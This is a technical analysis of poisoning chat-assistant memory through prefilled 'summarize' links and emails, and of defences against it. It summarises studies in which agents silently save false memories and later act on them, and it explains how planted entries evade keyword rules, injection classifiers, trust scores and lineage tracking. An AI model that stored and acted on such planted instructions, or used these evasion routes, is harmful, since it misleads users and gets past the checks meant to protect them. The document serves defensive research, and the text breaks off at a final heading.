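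Some evidence supports filtering entries before the system saves them. *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested memory systems on pharmacology material with eight distracting items for each useful one. Accuracy was 96.6% when the system filtered entries as it wrote them and 32% when it filtered nothing. Filtering only when the system read its memory also failed once there were enough distracting items. However, the test did not include an attacker trying to get past the filter.

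A source preference from one session started by a link should take effect only if the user expresses it again in a session they started themselves. After Maren clicks the button, Tallowmere's entry waits in the holding area. If she opens a new chat a month later and types that she likes Tallowmere's guides and wants the assistant to use them for tax questions, the preference takes effect.

Maren's new sentence would have been enough by itself, since under the table's rules the provider saves a source preference that the user states. Holding Tallowmere's entry therefore has the same effect on answers as refusing it, but it leaves the provider with a record. The provider can then compare the entry with other users' entries, show Maren what a website tried to save, and ask her a sensible question if she later mentions "that accounting site I saved". The held entry must never count as evidence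 for the preference, for example by making the background process more likely to infer it.

Facts and style preferences can have a looser condition, such as the user mentioning them in passing in a later session. Held entries are also personal data, so the provider should delete them after a fixed period. A few months is probably long enough.

A gate that only counted repetitions would be easy to fool. Tallowmere has a button on every blog post, and Maren, who liked the first summary, may well click another. The same request would then appear in two of her sessions, although she hadn't expressed the preference in either. The second link could also come from a partner's website.

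The assistant can produce the repetition without a second link. Suppose the system's summary of Maren's first chat says that she trusts Tallowmere. Two weeks later, she starts a new chat by typing a question about tax. Recall adds the summary to the context, and the assistant begins its answer with "Since you trust Tallowmere". When the background process reads this chat, it finds the preference in a session that Maren started without a link.

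To prevent both, the gate should count only words that the user typed in a session with no link text in its context, and only if those words name the source and state the preference by themselves. A second link and the assistant's sentence both fail because Maren didn't type them. A reply such as "sounds good" doesn't count either, since it doesn't name the source. The rule should also exclude pasted text and suggested replies that the user only clicked.

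The gate also has to account for what the user says later. Maren might write in March that she relies on Tallowmere and in April that she has stopped. Both sentences have the right label, but releasing the first without the second would misrepresent her. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) shows that a gate that checks only origin accepts a history in which someone has replayed, reordered or left out user messages. The paper's own gate authorises actions within one session and requires all the user's messages in order. A memory gate doesn't need the complete history, but it should check for later statements about the same source and follow the latest one.

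### Laundering

The second link and the assistant's own summary are both examples of laundering, which removes the signs that content came from an untrusted source but keeps its effect. Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens when a language model writes the memories. They tested open Qwen, Llama and Mistral models on tasks from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. When the prompt didn't tell the models to keep track of sources, 96% to 100% of attacks produced a memory that presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something similar.

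With one of the smaller Qwen models, only 8% of the attacks led to a harmful action, but 99% of the memories no longer recorded where they came from. A provider that tested only for harmful actions would have missed almost all of the laundering. The models were fairly small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the memory systems of commercial assistants may do better.

Writing a memory's source into its text isn't enough to stop attacks. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded 97% of the time when the memories contained readable notes about their sources but no gate enforced them, compared with 87% when there were no notes. With only 30 attacks, the difference could be due to chance, but the notes didn't lower the success rate.

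*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system designed to track content as it is repeatedly rewritten. The system records which earlier entries went into each memory and weights the influence of each entry from 0 to 1. If an untrusted entry's weight exceeds a threshold, the new memory is also labeled untrusted. Before a sensitive action, such as a bank transfer, the system checks whether the memory that led to it derives from an outside source. In scripted tests, the system stopped all three kinds of attack tried, whereas cryptographic signatures alone stopped one.

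The scheme's weak point is its weights, which can shrink until the untrusted label is lost. Suppose the model that estimates them starts at 0.9 and each further rewriting multiplies the weight by 0.7. At the fifth step, the weight is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the label disappears, and by default the system then treats the memory as trusted. A background process that regularly rewrites a user's profile could reach five steps quite soon. Ouyang and Hou themselves report this failure and a simpler one, in which the record omits the untrusted entry. Stricter settings prevented both failures in their tests, but one of the settings also blocked a reminder that came directly from the user, which was one of the four harmless workflows tested.

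In a preprint from June 2026, Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that any defence is unsafe if it judges a memory by its content or by a record of descent that an attacker can break. The argument rests on three laundering channels:

- **Self-summarisation.** The agent rewrites outside content as its own note, as in the chat about tax.
- **Trusted-tool echo.** A trusted tool returns content that the attacker controls. In a chat assistant, the provider's own search of past chats could do this.
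- **Manufactured corroboration.** The attacker plants several untrusted items that agree with each other, as Tallowmere does with a button on every post.

Louck's system, TMA-NM, fixes each memory's authority when it is saved, according to the channel its content came through. Summaries of untrusted content stay untrusted, as does the output of a tool that received untrusted input. An untrusted memory cannot by itself justify what Louck calls a consequential action, such as making a payment, changing a setting or sending data. Only confirmation by two independent trusted parties, for example a company's supplier register and its bank, or a fresh authorisation by the user can lift this restriction. The user's authorisation covers one specific action and works only once.

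Louck tested TMA-NM and four alternatives on eight models from six companies. The table gives the share of attacks that led to the action the attacker wanted. "Laundered" is the average over the three channels.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging the content | 0% | 68% |
| Following descent | 0% | 47% |
| Controlling information flow within one session | 84% | 68% |
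| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

TMA-NM also allowed every legitimate action that had enough confirmation. In a separate test with Mem0, a memory framework used in real products, attacks succeeded in half of the episodes without a defence and in none of 96 with TMA-NM. This is encouraging for chat assistants because the labels survived even though Mem0 rewrites stored content.

These results depend on several conditions. For links, the most important is that every label is correct. TMA-NM assigns text one of four origins (the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or untrusted outside content), and it treats text that arrives as the user's prompt as the user's own. Tallowmere's prefilled prompt would therefore receive full authority, and TMA-NM would protect it from then on as if it were Maren's own wish. The scheme works here only if the provider already labels text from links and treats it as outside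 content.

Xu and colleagues tested their gate with missing or forged records. With 20% of the source information missing, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went through fell to 81%. With 10% of user confirmations forged, about 9% of attacks succeeded. A provider that isn't sure of an origin should therefore leave it unknown rather than guess "user".

The formal proof covers a small model that has three memory slots, allows at most two sessions and requires two trusted parties. A program checked all 3,270 states the model can reach. Louck extends the result to any number of memories and sessions with an argument that a program has only partly checked.

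Louck also wrote the benchmark and built the versions of the rival defences that were tested. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which presents a competing design, points out that the information-flow defence in Louck's test treats retrieved memory as trusted, so its failure doesn't show that every such defence would fail. The defence that follows descent was also set to allow actions when its records were inconclusive. Louck tried a stricter version on three models. It stopped laundering by self-summarisation, but 74% of attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded, and it blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

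TMA-NM's 0% follows almost directly from its rule, because the benchmark supplies correct labels and TMA-NM refuses any action based on an untrusted value that nobody has confirmed. The more useful findings are that the rule didn't block legitimate actions and that the other approaches failed so often. When Louck gave the attacker control of two independent trusted parties, 67% of attacks succeeded against TMA-NM as well.

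### What this leaves undone for recommendations

Louck states that the guarantee covers actions, not answers. Untrusted memories can still influence what the assistant writes. Showing where a memory came from helps, but biased answers are only "mitigated, not eliminated". Louck reports that answer bias remained high under every defence in the study, including TMA-NM.

This is the main gap for recommendation poisoning. When Maren asks which payroll software to choose, the assistant doesn't pay anyone, change a setting or send her data anywhere, so the check on actions never runs. TMA-NM could label the memory about Tallowmere correctly and work exactly as Louck intended, and the assistant could still rank Tallowmere first.

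The other defences have the same gap. Xu and colleagues' gate allows outside content to support actions that only read information. Ouyang and Hou even count it as a success when an agent saves a summary of an outside document to memory and later uses it to answer a question. Allowing these uses makes sense if the danger is a fraudulent bank transfer, but Tallowmere gets its recommendation in the same way.

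A provider can keep the labels and the rule that summaries inherit them, but it has to apply the check earlier, when the system writes a memory and again when it adds one to the model's context. Under the decision table, the provider therefore refuses or holds source preferences that these systems would store with a warning label.

Confirmation by two trusted parties doesn't work well for memories about whom a user trusts. A supplier register and a bank can confirm an account number, and two independent reviewers could confirm that Tallowmere's guides are accurate, but only Maren can confirm whom she trusts.

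The design by Jiang and colleagues is probably the closest published one, because it controls what the model can read as well as what it can do. It trusts only text the user typed and content whose exact wording someone has confirmed. Pasted text, tool outputs and automatic summaries are untrusted, and the model receives a placeholder for them until someone approves the content. If the provider also treated link text as untrusted, an unapproved memory about Tallowmere couldn't affect the ranking through that system.

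Once approved, content can influence answers freely, and Jiang and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't establish that recommendations are unbiased. They haven't measured how much work the confirmations would be for people. A chat provider could limit that work by hiding only unapproved memories from the model and letting it read web pages as usual.

Once enough users have confirmed an entry, the system shares it with others, who no longer need to approve it. This may suit technical knowledge, but it would be risky for source preferences, because a company with a popular button could collect many careless approvals. An approval from Maren should apply only to her own memory.

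The gate doesn't work reliably for text whose label is wrong or missing. If Maren copies a prompt from a website and an older version of the app doesn't record that she pasted it, Tallowmere's sentence gets the "user" label and is saved under the table's rules. Preferences that the assistant saved before the provider introduced labels have no recorded origin. In both cases, the provider has to judge the text by its wording.

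## Checking the content of a proposed memory

When the label is missing or wrong, the write gate can still read the proposed memory itself. Most published checks flag entries that look suspicious in some way. Suppose the gate receives these four entries for Maren:

- Prefers metric units.
- Trusts the BMJ for health information. (The BMJ is a British medical journal.)
- Tallowmere is the leading source on small-business accounting.
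- Is interested in Tallowmere's one-click payroll, which saves small shops hours every month.

The entry about payroll is an advertisement phrased as an interest of Maren's.

### Keyword rules and risk points

The simplest check searches for telltale phrases. Microsoft gives "trusted source" and "recommend [Company] first" as typical wording in promotional prompts, and a rule that looked for such phrases would catch many of them. The rule would take little compute, and engineers could easily see why it had flagged something. But users write such phrases too, and promoters can easily choose different ones. The provider also needs separate lists for the prompt from the link and the entry that the assistant writes, because the word "remember" appears in the prompt but usually not in the entry.

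Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, proposes a more elaborate version for the security company Forcepoint. The system stores each memory with its source, the type of source, the time of creation and whether the user has confirmed it. It then adds up risk points:

- 30 for wording such as "from now on"
- 30 for a company, contact or web domain that the system hasn't seen before
- 40 for a contradiction with an existing memory
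- 20 for a sensitive subject, such as payment instructions or vendor details

The source's reputation also counts, though Faizan doesn't assign it points. Depending on the score, the system can reject the memory, quarantine it, ask the user or mark it as untrusted. If a new memory contradicts an old one, the system holds the new one until the user confirms it.

Suppose Maren, who has never mentioned the BMJ before, types "from now on, use the BMJ for health questions." Her request scores 60 if the system counts the journal as a new outside source. A link containing a request for her assistant to use Tallowmere for accounting questions from now on also scores 60. Only the origin of each request distinguishes them, so the metadata is more useful here than the points.

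Faizan includes a short demonstration program, which he describes as a concept and hasn't evaluated. Its scoring is simpler: it adds 25 points for each of four word patterns and another 25 if the user hasn't confirmed the memory, and treats a score of 50 as risky. All four of Maren's entries score 25 and pass. If the third entry said "trusted source" instead of "leading source", it would score 50 and the program would stop it. A commercial product would have longer lists, but a promoter could still get past them by using a phrase they don't include.

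### Three attacks used in tests

The best evidence on content checks comes from tests with three attacks. MINJA (Dong and colleagues, 2025) targets agents whose users share one memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who asks questions that contain a false instruction. The agent stores these exchanges and may draw on them when another user asks something similar. In January 2026, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the attack on an agent that looks up health records (*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*). Their false instruction redirected one patient's identifier to another patient's record.

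The other two attacks arrive as messages to a person whose agent reads their mail. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) present GhostWriter, which uses emails and calendar invitations. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present MEMGHOST, in which a specially trained language model writes the emails. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent saves the false memory, gives the user no sign of it and later acts on it.

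| Attack | Systems tested | Models | Success without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA, repeated by Sunil and colleagues | A research agent for health records | GPT-4o-mini; Llama 3.1 8B | 62% and 53% |
| GhostWriter | Research versions of five memory agents, including Mem0 and Letta | GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B | 98% saved; about 60% took effect |
| MEMGHOST | OpenClaw, a personal agent; an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK | GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw; Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the other | 87.5% and 71.4% |

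None of these systems is a consumer chat assistant. OpenClaw comes closest because it is a working personal agent, not a laboratory model. The MEMGHOST figures are for agents that checked the inbox on a schedule. When the user asked the agent to check the mail instead, success fell to 75% on OpenClaw and 48% on the other agent.

The MINJA figures are for an agent that starts with an empty memory. According to Sunil and colleagues, the original study reported attack success rates above 70% on most datasets, also under idealised conditions. When they gave the agent six ordinary memories beforehand, two of them about the patient in question, the success rate fell to 7% with GPT-4o-mini and zero with Llama. The agent supplied only the three most similar memories to the model, and correct memories tended to take the places of false ones. When it supplied ten, the rate rose to 38% with GPT-4o-mini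 and 27% with Llama. The test covered only one pair of patients and one question, so the exact figures don't mean much.

Maren would probably get little of this protection. She has no saved memories about accounting sources that could displace Tallowmere's, and some assistants give the model much of their memory whatever the user asks.

Zhang and colleagues also tried blunt emails that told the agent to save something silently. These never worked with GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, so fairly recent models seem to resist crude requests in email. This is weak evidence about links, because their text arrives as the user's own prompt.

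### Injection classifiers

An injection classifier is a model that looks for text written to give instructions to an AI system. Torres and colleagues tested two detectors on two versions of each GhostWriter message, one that gave orders and one that stated a false fact or made a polite request. DataFilter, a model trained to detect injections, found none of the messages in either version. PromptArmor, which prompts a general-purpose model to look for injections, found 85% of the orders but only 6% of the false facts and polite requests. The model tended to treat an authoritative tone as the sign of an attack.

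The results for MEMGHOST are similar. Zhang and colleagues report that a detector called DataSentinel missed 92% of the emails. They also found that Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside content, still saved the false memory in 49% of cases. They give no figures for how often these defences interfered with legitimate messages or memories.

Promotional prompts are usually polite, so a classifier will probably miss most of them. None of Maren's four entries contains an instruction. Lin and colleagues cite research in which plain false statements got past content screening. They add that a group of slightly biased memories can change an agent's behaviour long before any one of them triggers a classifier.

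Microsoft 365 Copilot uses classifiers of this kind. Microsoft wrote in June 2026 that they inspect content for malicious input and strip it out before the system writes a memory, but it gives no test results. With source preferences, stripping may remove the instruction but leave the claim behind. For example, if the classifier deletes "always recommend Tallowmere" from a longer passage, the system could still save the statement that Tallowmere is the leading source.

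A limit on length doesn't help much either. In *Trojan Hippo*, Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) studied memories planted to steal personal data. They tried cutting every entry to 80 characters, alongside three defences based mainly on where the content came from. The limit makes sense against an attack that has to store both a trigger and an instruction to send the data somewhere. But a planted recommendation such as "Trusts Tallowmere for small-business accounting" takes only 47 characters, so it would be saved in full.

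### A model that scores the risk

A provider can also have a language model score each proposed memory and let ordinary code make the decision. Torres and colleagues built a defence called AM-Sentry that does this at three levels of strictness. At the loosest level, the model only decides whether the memory would be useful. At the middle level, it gives four scores between 0 and 1, which the code combines into two values:

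usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The code saves a proposed memory if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction scores 1 for type, a preference 0.5 and a fact 0. A statement by the user scores 1 for origin, an untrusted email 0.2 and an unknown source 0.

With these numbers, a preference always passes the vulnerability test, because even one from an unknown source scores 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, which is below the limit. Whether Tallowmere's entry is saved therefore depends on the usefulness test. If the model rates the entry as moderately useful and gives it medium trust, both scores are 0.5, the result is 0.5 and the code saves it. With low trust, the result is 0.3 and the code rejects it. A real accounting company with a decent blog will probably get at least medium trust.

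The strictest level uses a checklist of seven items, including the source, contradictions with other memories and whether the text gives instructions. The code rejects anything that scores badly on potential for harm. A second model then looks for signs that the text has manipulated the first one. In tests, the polite messages were the hardest to detect. The middle level let through at least 70% of them with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini. The strictest level let through an average of 15% with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek and Gemini, but 77% with the small Llama model.

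AM-Sentry can also screen memories again when the agent retrieves them. With both checks at their strictest, the share of attacks that took effect averaged less than 12% for the three stronger models and 20% for Llama, a large improvement on 60%. But the attackers didn't know about the defence, and an attacker who did could adapt the wording to the checklist.

Torres and colleagues measured how well the agents answered questions and carried out tasks after a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events. With AM-Sentry, the match between the reference answers and those of A-Mem, one of the five agents, fell by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell more for some of the other agents, especially with Llama. Torres and colleagues didn't count the wanted memories that AM-Sentry rejected.

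That week consisted of contacts, deadlines and meetings, which are different from what a chat assistant remembers about Maren. The strict checklist gives text that "could change agent behavior" the worst score for potential harm. Every preference is meant to change the assistant's behavior, including the one for metric units. In a chat assistant, the same checklist could therefore reject many more wanted memories than this test suggests.

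Sunil and colleagues show that such scores can go badly wrong. They tested a defence that combined keyword rules, a model-based classifier and a trust score from 0 to 1 against 101 poisoned questions. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 proposed memories reached the last check and the system rejected all of them, including harmless ones, so it prevented poisoning only by leaving the memory empty.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same defence saved 82 of 151 proposed memories, and 54 of those were poisoned. Each poisoned entry contained the marker "Knowledge:", which was on the list of suspicious keywords, and Sunil and colleagues don't explain why the keyword rule failed to stop them. All 82 saved memories had a perfect trust score of 1.0, so no threshold could have separated the poisoned entries from the harmless ones. The researchers conclude that the score measured the model's confidence, not safety. They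 don't say how many of the 69 rejected memories were harmless. The runs measured only what the system stored, not how often the agent went on to confuse the two patients.

### Contradiction with existing memories

Faizan's system, AM-Sentry and MIVL all check whether a proposed memory contradicts the assistant's existing memories. MIVL, described in *MemSentry* (2026), combines contradictions with the memory's source, timing, wording and change in meaning into one weighted score. Checking for contradictions works well for questions with a single right answer. In Faizan's example, a company's assistant has already saved the name of the official travel provider when a web page names a different one. Only one can be right, so the system holds back the new entry.

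Preferences for sources rarely conflict in this way. Maren can trust Tallowmere, her accountant and the tax office at the same time. If she has never told the assistant whom she trusts on accounting, Tallowmere's entry has nothing to contradict. The check can even protect the planted entry, because once Tallowmere is saved as her preferred source, her own later statement that she prefers somebody else is treated as the contradiction. The gate should therefore let a statement with the "user" label replace an older entry with a weaker label.

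A related defence, A-MemGuard, treats agreement among memories as a sign that they are sound. It compares the reasoning that an agent derives from several related memories and looks for the one that deviates. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that this works when the attacker plants few entries but fails when they plant many consistent ones, because the false entries then form the consensus. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) makes the same objection to checks for unusual entries in general, and adds that an attacker can make a single false entry look ordinary. Torres and colleagues doubt that A-MemGuard's method applies to memories of facts, since these contain no reasoning to compare.

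### Comparison with what the user asked for

A provider can also compare a memory write with the user's request. Microsoft 365 Copilot does this with a check called Task Adherence, which Microsoft says is designed to run on every explicit memory write. The check looks for mismatches between what the user wanted and the tools the model calls. For example, if a user asks only for a summary of a web page, and hidden text on the page makes the assistant call its memory tool, that call doesn't match the request.

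Tallowmere's link creates no mismatch, because the request to remember is part of what appears to be Maren's own message. A more careful check that compared the wording of the entry with that of the request would find no mismatch either. This is an inference from Microsoft's description. Microsoft publishes no results for Task Adherence, and nobody seems to have tested such a check on prompts from links.

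In the nearest published test, Zhang and colleagues ran AgentDoG, a model that compares everything an agent did with the task the user gave it. The case was easier because the users had asked only for help with their mail, so saving a false memory didn't match their request. AgentDoG still missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40% of those on the agent built with the Claude Code SDK. AgentDoG may perform better or worse than Microsoft's product, but the result suggests that even a real mismatch is hard to spot when an email makes saving the memory seem reasonable.

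The provider can fix the check by comparing the proposed memory only with text that has the "user" label. But the fixed check depends on the same labels as the rest of the gate, so it fails when those labels are wrong. It also doesn't cover memories that a background process infers, because there is no request to compare them with.

### Where the wording can't decide

The table shows how the checks would probably treat Maren's four entries if they all arrived through links that asked the assistant to remember them. The keyword rule here flags "trust", "source" and "recommend". Nobody has run this test, so the results are estimates based on how each check works.

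| Entry | Keyword rule | Injection classifier | Scoring model | Contradiction check | Intent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers metric units | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Trusts the BMJ for health | Flag | Pass | Probably pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tallowmere is the leading source | Flag | Pass | Probably flag | Pass | Pass |
| Interested in Tallowmere's payroll | Pass | Pass | Uncertain | Pass | Pass |

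The entry about metric units would do little harm even if a website had written it. At worst, Maren would get a recipe in grams when she wanted ounces, and she would notice.

The BMJ entry is the clearest example of a memory that can't be judged by its wording. The assistant should save it if Maren typed it but not if a summary button supplied it, and the sentence is the same in both cases. A scoring model will probably approve it because the BMJ has a good reputation, but that reputation doesn't show whether Maren chose it.

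The entry that calls Tallowmere the leading source makes a claim about Tallowmere and doesn't mention Maren. A scoring model can recognise this and classify the entry as a source preference, which the gate then handles under its stricter rules. The gate still can't reject every such sentence, because people do type things like "the tax office is the best source on this, remember that".

The payroll entry combines a possible fact about Maren with marketing copy. A model can remove the part about saving hours every month, since that describes the product, and leave only the claim that she is interested in Tallowmere's payroll software. That claim might be true. She clicked a button on a post about payroll, and a background process could reasonably draw the same conclusion from a question she wrote herself. If the claim is false, the shorter entry is harder to recognise as an advertisement than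 the original.

Content checks are still worth having because they can identify source preferences, remove obvious sales copy and stop crude attacks with little effort. They should only make the gate's decision stricter. A high trust score should never release an entry from the holding area, since a well-written poisoned entry can get a perfect score. When an entry has the "user" label but reads like marketing, perhaps because Maren pasted it from a website, the gate can prompt her to confirm it before saving it.

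A provider testing its checks should include pairs of identical sentences, one typed by a user and one planted through a link. A check that reads only the sentence must treat both the same way, so it will either save the planted one or reject the wanted one. The provider should also report how many wanted memories of each kind a check rejects, because a check that seldom rejects deadlines may still reject most preferences.

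## Finding a source that is being promoted to many users

The sentence "trusts Tallowmere for accounting" looks the same whether Maren typed it or a button planted it, but other users' accounts can help show which happened. If 40 people with nothing obvious in common acquire a preference for Tallowmere within a month, and hardly anyone had mentioned the company to the assistant before, there is probably a campaign, in which one party tries to plant the same source preference in many users' memories.

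Only the provider can see that a source is being promoted to many users. If a campaign reaches one user in 100,000, an employer with 5,000 staff would expect 0.05 cases and usually find none. A provider with 100 million users would expect 1,000.

The provider should count every source preference its systems propose saving, including those the write gate holds or refuses. If it counted only saved entries, an effective gate would hide the promotion campaigns. It should also count any "fact" that names a company, since a promoter may have disguised a preference as a fact, and it should treat the company's name and web domain as the same target.

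Comparing users matters most for text that reaches the gate without a link label, because the gate already holds preferences that arrive through links. Suppose Tallowmere's buttons open the assistant for some readers and copy a prompt to the clipboard for others. The provider can detect the campaign from the labelled proposals and then be stricter with the pasted ones. It also learns which older memories to check and which company to contact.

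### Signals of a campaign

A provider could use five signals:

- The domain gets more proposals than it normally does.
- An unusually large share of them come from link-started sessions.
- The prompts behind them have nearly identical wording.
- The proposals start suddenly or arrive in bursts.
- The users came from the same referring site, meaning the website that contained the link.

Providers can compare wording more easily in the prompts than in the saved entries, because the assistant writes the entries in its own style. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes Microsoft's demonstration, in which the assistant saved an entry under "Interests" that called the fictional site the user's preferred source for productivity advice. If an assistant writes all its entries like that, entries that record honest preferences will look alike too.

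The prompts follow a few patterns. Microsoft published six short examples, apparently from different companies. Five contain the word "remember", and three open with the same request to summarize and analyze. If the provider replaces the company, address and subject with blanks, many such prompts will match one of a handful of templates. But companies often share a template only because they use the same tool. Forty companies that use the same plugin are running 40 campaigns, so the provider needs to count templates and promoted domains separately.

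A provider that looks for sudden increases can miss a promoted source, because the button promoting it stays in place. Proposals to remember Tallowmere might rise from almost none to ten a week when the company installs the plugin, then stay at ten for years. If the provider keeps recalculating the normal level from all proposals, it will soon treat ten a week as normal. It should base the normal level on preferences that users typed.

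The provider can't always identify the referring site. The Sec-Fetch-Site header shows that a request came from another website but not which one. Browsers usually name the site in the Referer header, but a website can turn this off.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the provider watches one million little-known domains, and each normally gets an average of 0.5 proposed source preferences a week. If users choose sources independently and at a steady rate, the weekly count for a domain follows a Poisson distribution:

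P(k proposals) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, where λ = 0.5

The provider raises an alarm when a domain's count reaches a threshold. The number of alarms expected by chance alone is the sum of the probabilities of all counts at or above that threshold, multiplied by one million domains.

| Alarm at | Probability for one domain in a week | False alarms a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.000172 | 172 |
| 6 or more | 0.000014 | 14 |
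| 7 or more | 0.000001 | 1 |
| 8 or more | 0.00000006 | 0.06 |

Five proposals in a week is ten times the normal level and very unlikely for any particular domain. But with a million domains, chance alone produces 172 such cases a week, which is a lot for people to review. Raising the threshold to eight reduces false alarms to about one every 16 weeks, but a campaign that brings in six proposals a week will then usually go unnoticed.

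The threshold has to depend on how many proposals a domain normally gets. If a domain normally gets 20 a week, a threshold of 8 would raise an alarm almost every week. The threshold would have to be about 48 for alarms to be roughly as rare as they are at 8 for a domain that is seldom proposed.

### Why real counts break the model

People often don't choose sources independently. A lecturer might tell 30 students to have their assistants use a small statistics website for an assignment. A newspaper might write about a free tax calculator, and 200 readers might save it over the weekend. Both counts are far above 8, though neither website has done anything wrong.

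Even much milder variation makes the calculation badly wrong. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, which is 0.5 here. If the variance were 1 instead, because some domains and some weeks are busier than others, an alarm at 8 would produce about 1,000 false alarms a week rather than 0.06. This estimate uses a negative binomial distribution, a common model for counts like these. A provider should therefore set its thresholds from its own past counts and treat the formula as a rough guide.

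The share of proposals from links separates these cases better than the count does. Suppose that 5% of all source preferences proposed on the service come from link-started sessions (also an invented figure). If Tallowmere gets eight proposals and seven come from links, the probability of at least that many by chance is about 6 in a billion. If two of the 30 students' proposals come from links, the probability of at least that many by chance is about 45%.

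The table shows what the provider might see in each case. These are guesses, because nobody has published such data.

| Signal | Tallowmere's buttons | Class assignment | News story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals in a week | 8 | 30 | 200 |
| From link-started sessions | Nearly all | Few | Few |
| Wording of the prompts | Nearly identical | Similar if students copy the lecturer | Varied |
| Timing | Sudden start, then steady | One or two days | A peak that fades |
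| Referring site | Tallowmere's blog | Usually none | Usually none |

The lecturer could also send the students a prefilled link to save them typing. The assignment would then look like a campaign on most of the signals. The provider would be right to hold those preferences, because the students haven't stated them. But it would be wrong to penalise the statistics website, because signals strong enough to justify holding a memory don't establish who is responsible.

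### Lockstep detection

Facebook faced a related problem when companies bought Likes to make their Pages look popular. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes the detector Facebook used, which looks for lockstep behaviour, where a group of users Like the same Pages at around the same times.

CopyCatch flags a group if at least *n* users Like the same *m* or more Pages and, for each Page, all their Likes fall within one time window. Each Page has its own window. A looser version, which Facebook ran, also includes users who match on most of the Pages. With example limits of 20 users, five Pages and one week, a seller with 1,000 accounts could use all of them on four Pages. Each additional Page could then get at most 19 Likes a week from those accounts without triggering the detector. Facebook kept its real limits secret.

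The method relies on accounts being hard to obtain, which forces a seller to use the same ones for many customers. But Tallowmere doesn't need to control any accounts. Each click brings a new victim, and many victims will only ever have one planted preference. With *m* set to 1, CopyCatch's definition covers any 20 people who chose the same source in the same week, including the students.

The detector is still a useful model. It needs no labelled examples of fraud, which a provider starting now won't have, and it can compare more than time. Beutel and colleagues suggest that a version for product reviews could also compare IP addresses, tone and other features of the language. For memories, the provider could compare referring sites and prompt templates.

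*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) extended the idea to logins, photo uploads, app installations and Instagram follows. Its system, SynchroTrap, records each action as a user, a time and a constraint, such as the account being followed or the IP address. Two users' actions match if the constraint is the same and the times are close, for example within an hour. SynchroTrap then measures what fraction of two users' actions match over a longer period, such as a week, and groups users for whom this fraction is high.

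In one month, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff checked random samples and confirmed that over 99% of the accounts were malicious. The system discarded groups of 200 or fewer accounts, because the staff had found that only larger groups consisted almost entirely of malicious accounts. A provider that copied this threshold would miss a company promoting itself through a blog with few readers.

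SynchroTrap's method of comparing users doesn't transfer well either, because it relies on repeated actions, and two people who each save one source have too little history to compare. Its next step is more useful, because it extracts whatever a detected group has in common, such as a fraudulent app, which Facebook can use to block later attacks almost immediately. A provider could do the same with a prompt template or a promoted domain.

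Both systems caught many real people's accounts. Of 22 groups that Facebook investigated for CopyCatch, only five came from fake accounts. Malicious browser extensions caused 13, and the rest came from other malware, stolen passwords and social engineering. Facebook nevertheless removed some of the users' recent Likes and stopped them from liking Pages for a month. A memory provider shouldn't copy that penalty, since it would punish Maren for clicking a summary button. SynchroTrap's response was more careful, cancelling only actions that matched those of every other account in the group. For Maren, that would mean holding the Tallowmere entry and leaving everything else alone.

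### Fake reviews, recommender attacks and link spam

Fake-review detectors often check whether an account is real. For example, a new account whose only review gives a restaurant five stars is suspicious. *Towards Detecting Anomalous User Behavior in Online Social Networks*, by Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues, lists fake accounts, compromised accounts and collusion networks as ways to promote something. It also notes that a detector trained on known attacks can miss attacks the operator failed to label. Similarly, a classifier trained on the buttons now used to poison memories could miss the next method.

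Attacks on recommender systems work similarly. The attacker creates fake profiles that give high ratings to one product and plausible ratings to others, so that the system recommends the first product more widely. Detectors look for profiles that are too similar to each other or whose ratings of one item differ from everyone else's.

Signals about the accounts mostly fail to detect planted memories, because every victim could look like Maren, who has used her assistant for two years, has a normal history and did click the button. Fake profiles also change what everyone sees, whereas Tallowmere's entry changes only Maren's answers, so measures of how far an item's ratings depart from the consensus have no real equivalent here.

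Link-spam detection is a better model because it concerns websites. Search engines count links to a page in its favor, so some site owners build networks of pages that link to each other, and search engines look for links that exist only to influence rankings. Google's spam policies include two examples close to what the button tools do: low-quality links inside widgets that many sites install, and links repeated across many sites' footers or templates. In both cases the repetition reveals the scheme, and the search engine can act against the sites without blaming their visitors. Unlike planted memories, the links are public, so a search engine can crawl the whole network.

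Later work on social networks addressed attackers who try to avoid detection. Shah, Beutel and colleagues (2014) approached the problem from the attacker's side in *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox*. They noted that the usual spectral methods, which search the network's structure mathematically, look for large groups. Other researchers designed detectors for fake accounts that disguise themselves with ordinary activity. Research on assistants' memories has mostly taken a different approach. For example, *DriftGuard* (2026) presents a detector that estimates how much a retrieved memory contributes to a change in an agent's behaviour, without needing to compare different people's memories.

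### Microsoft's keyword search

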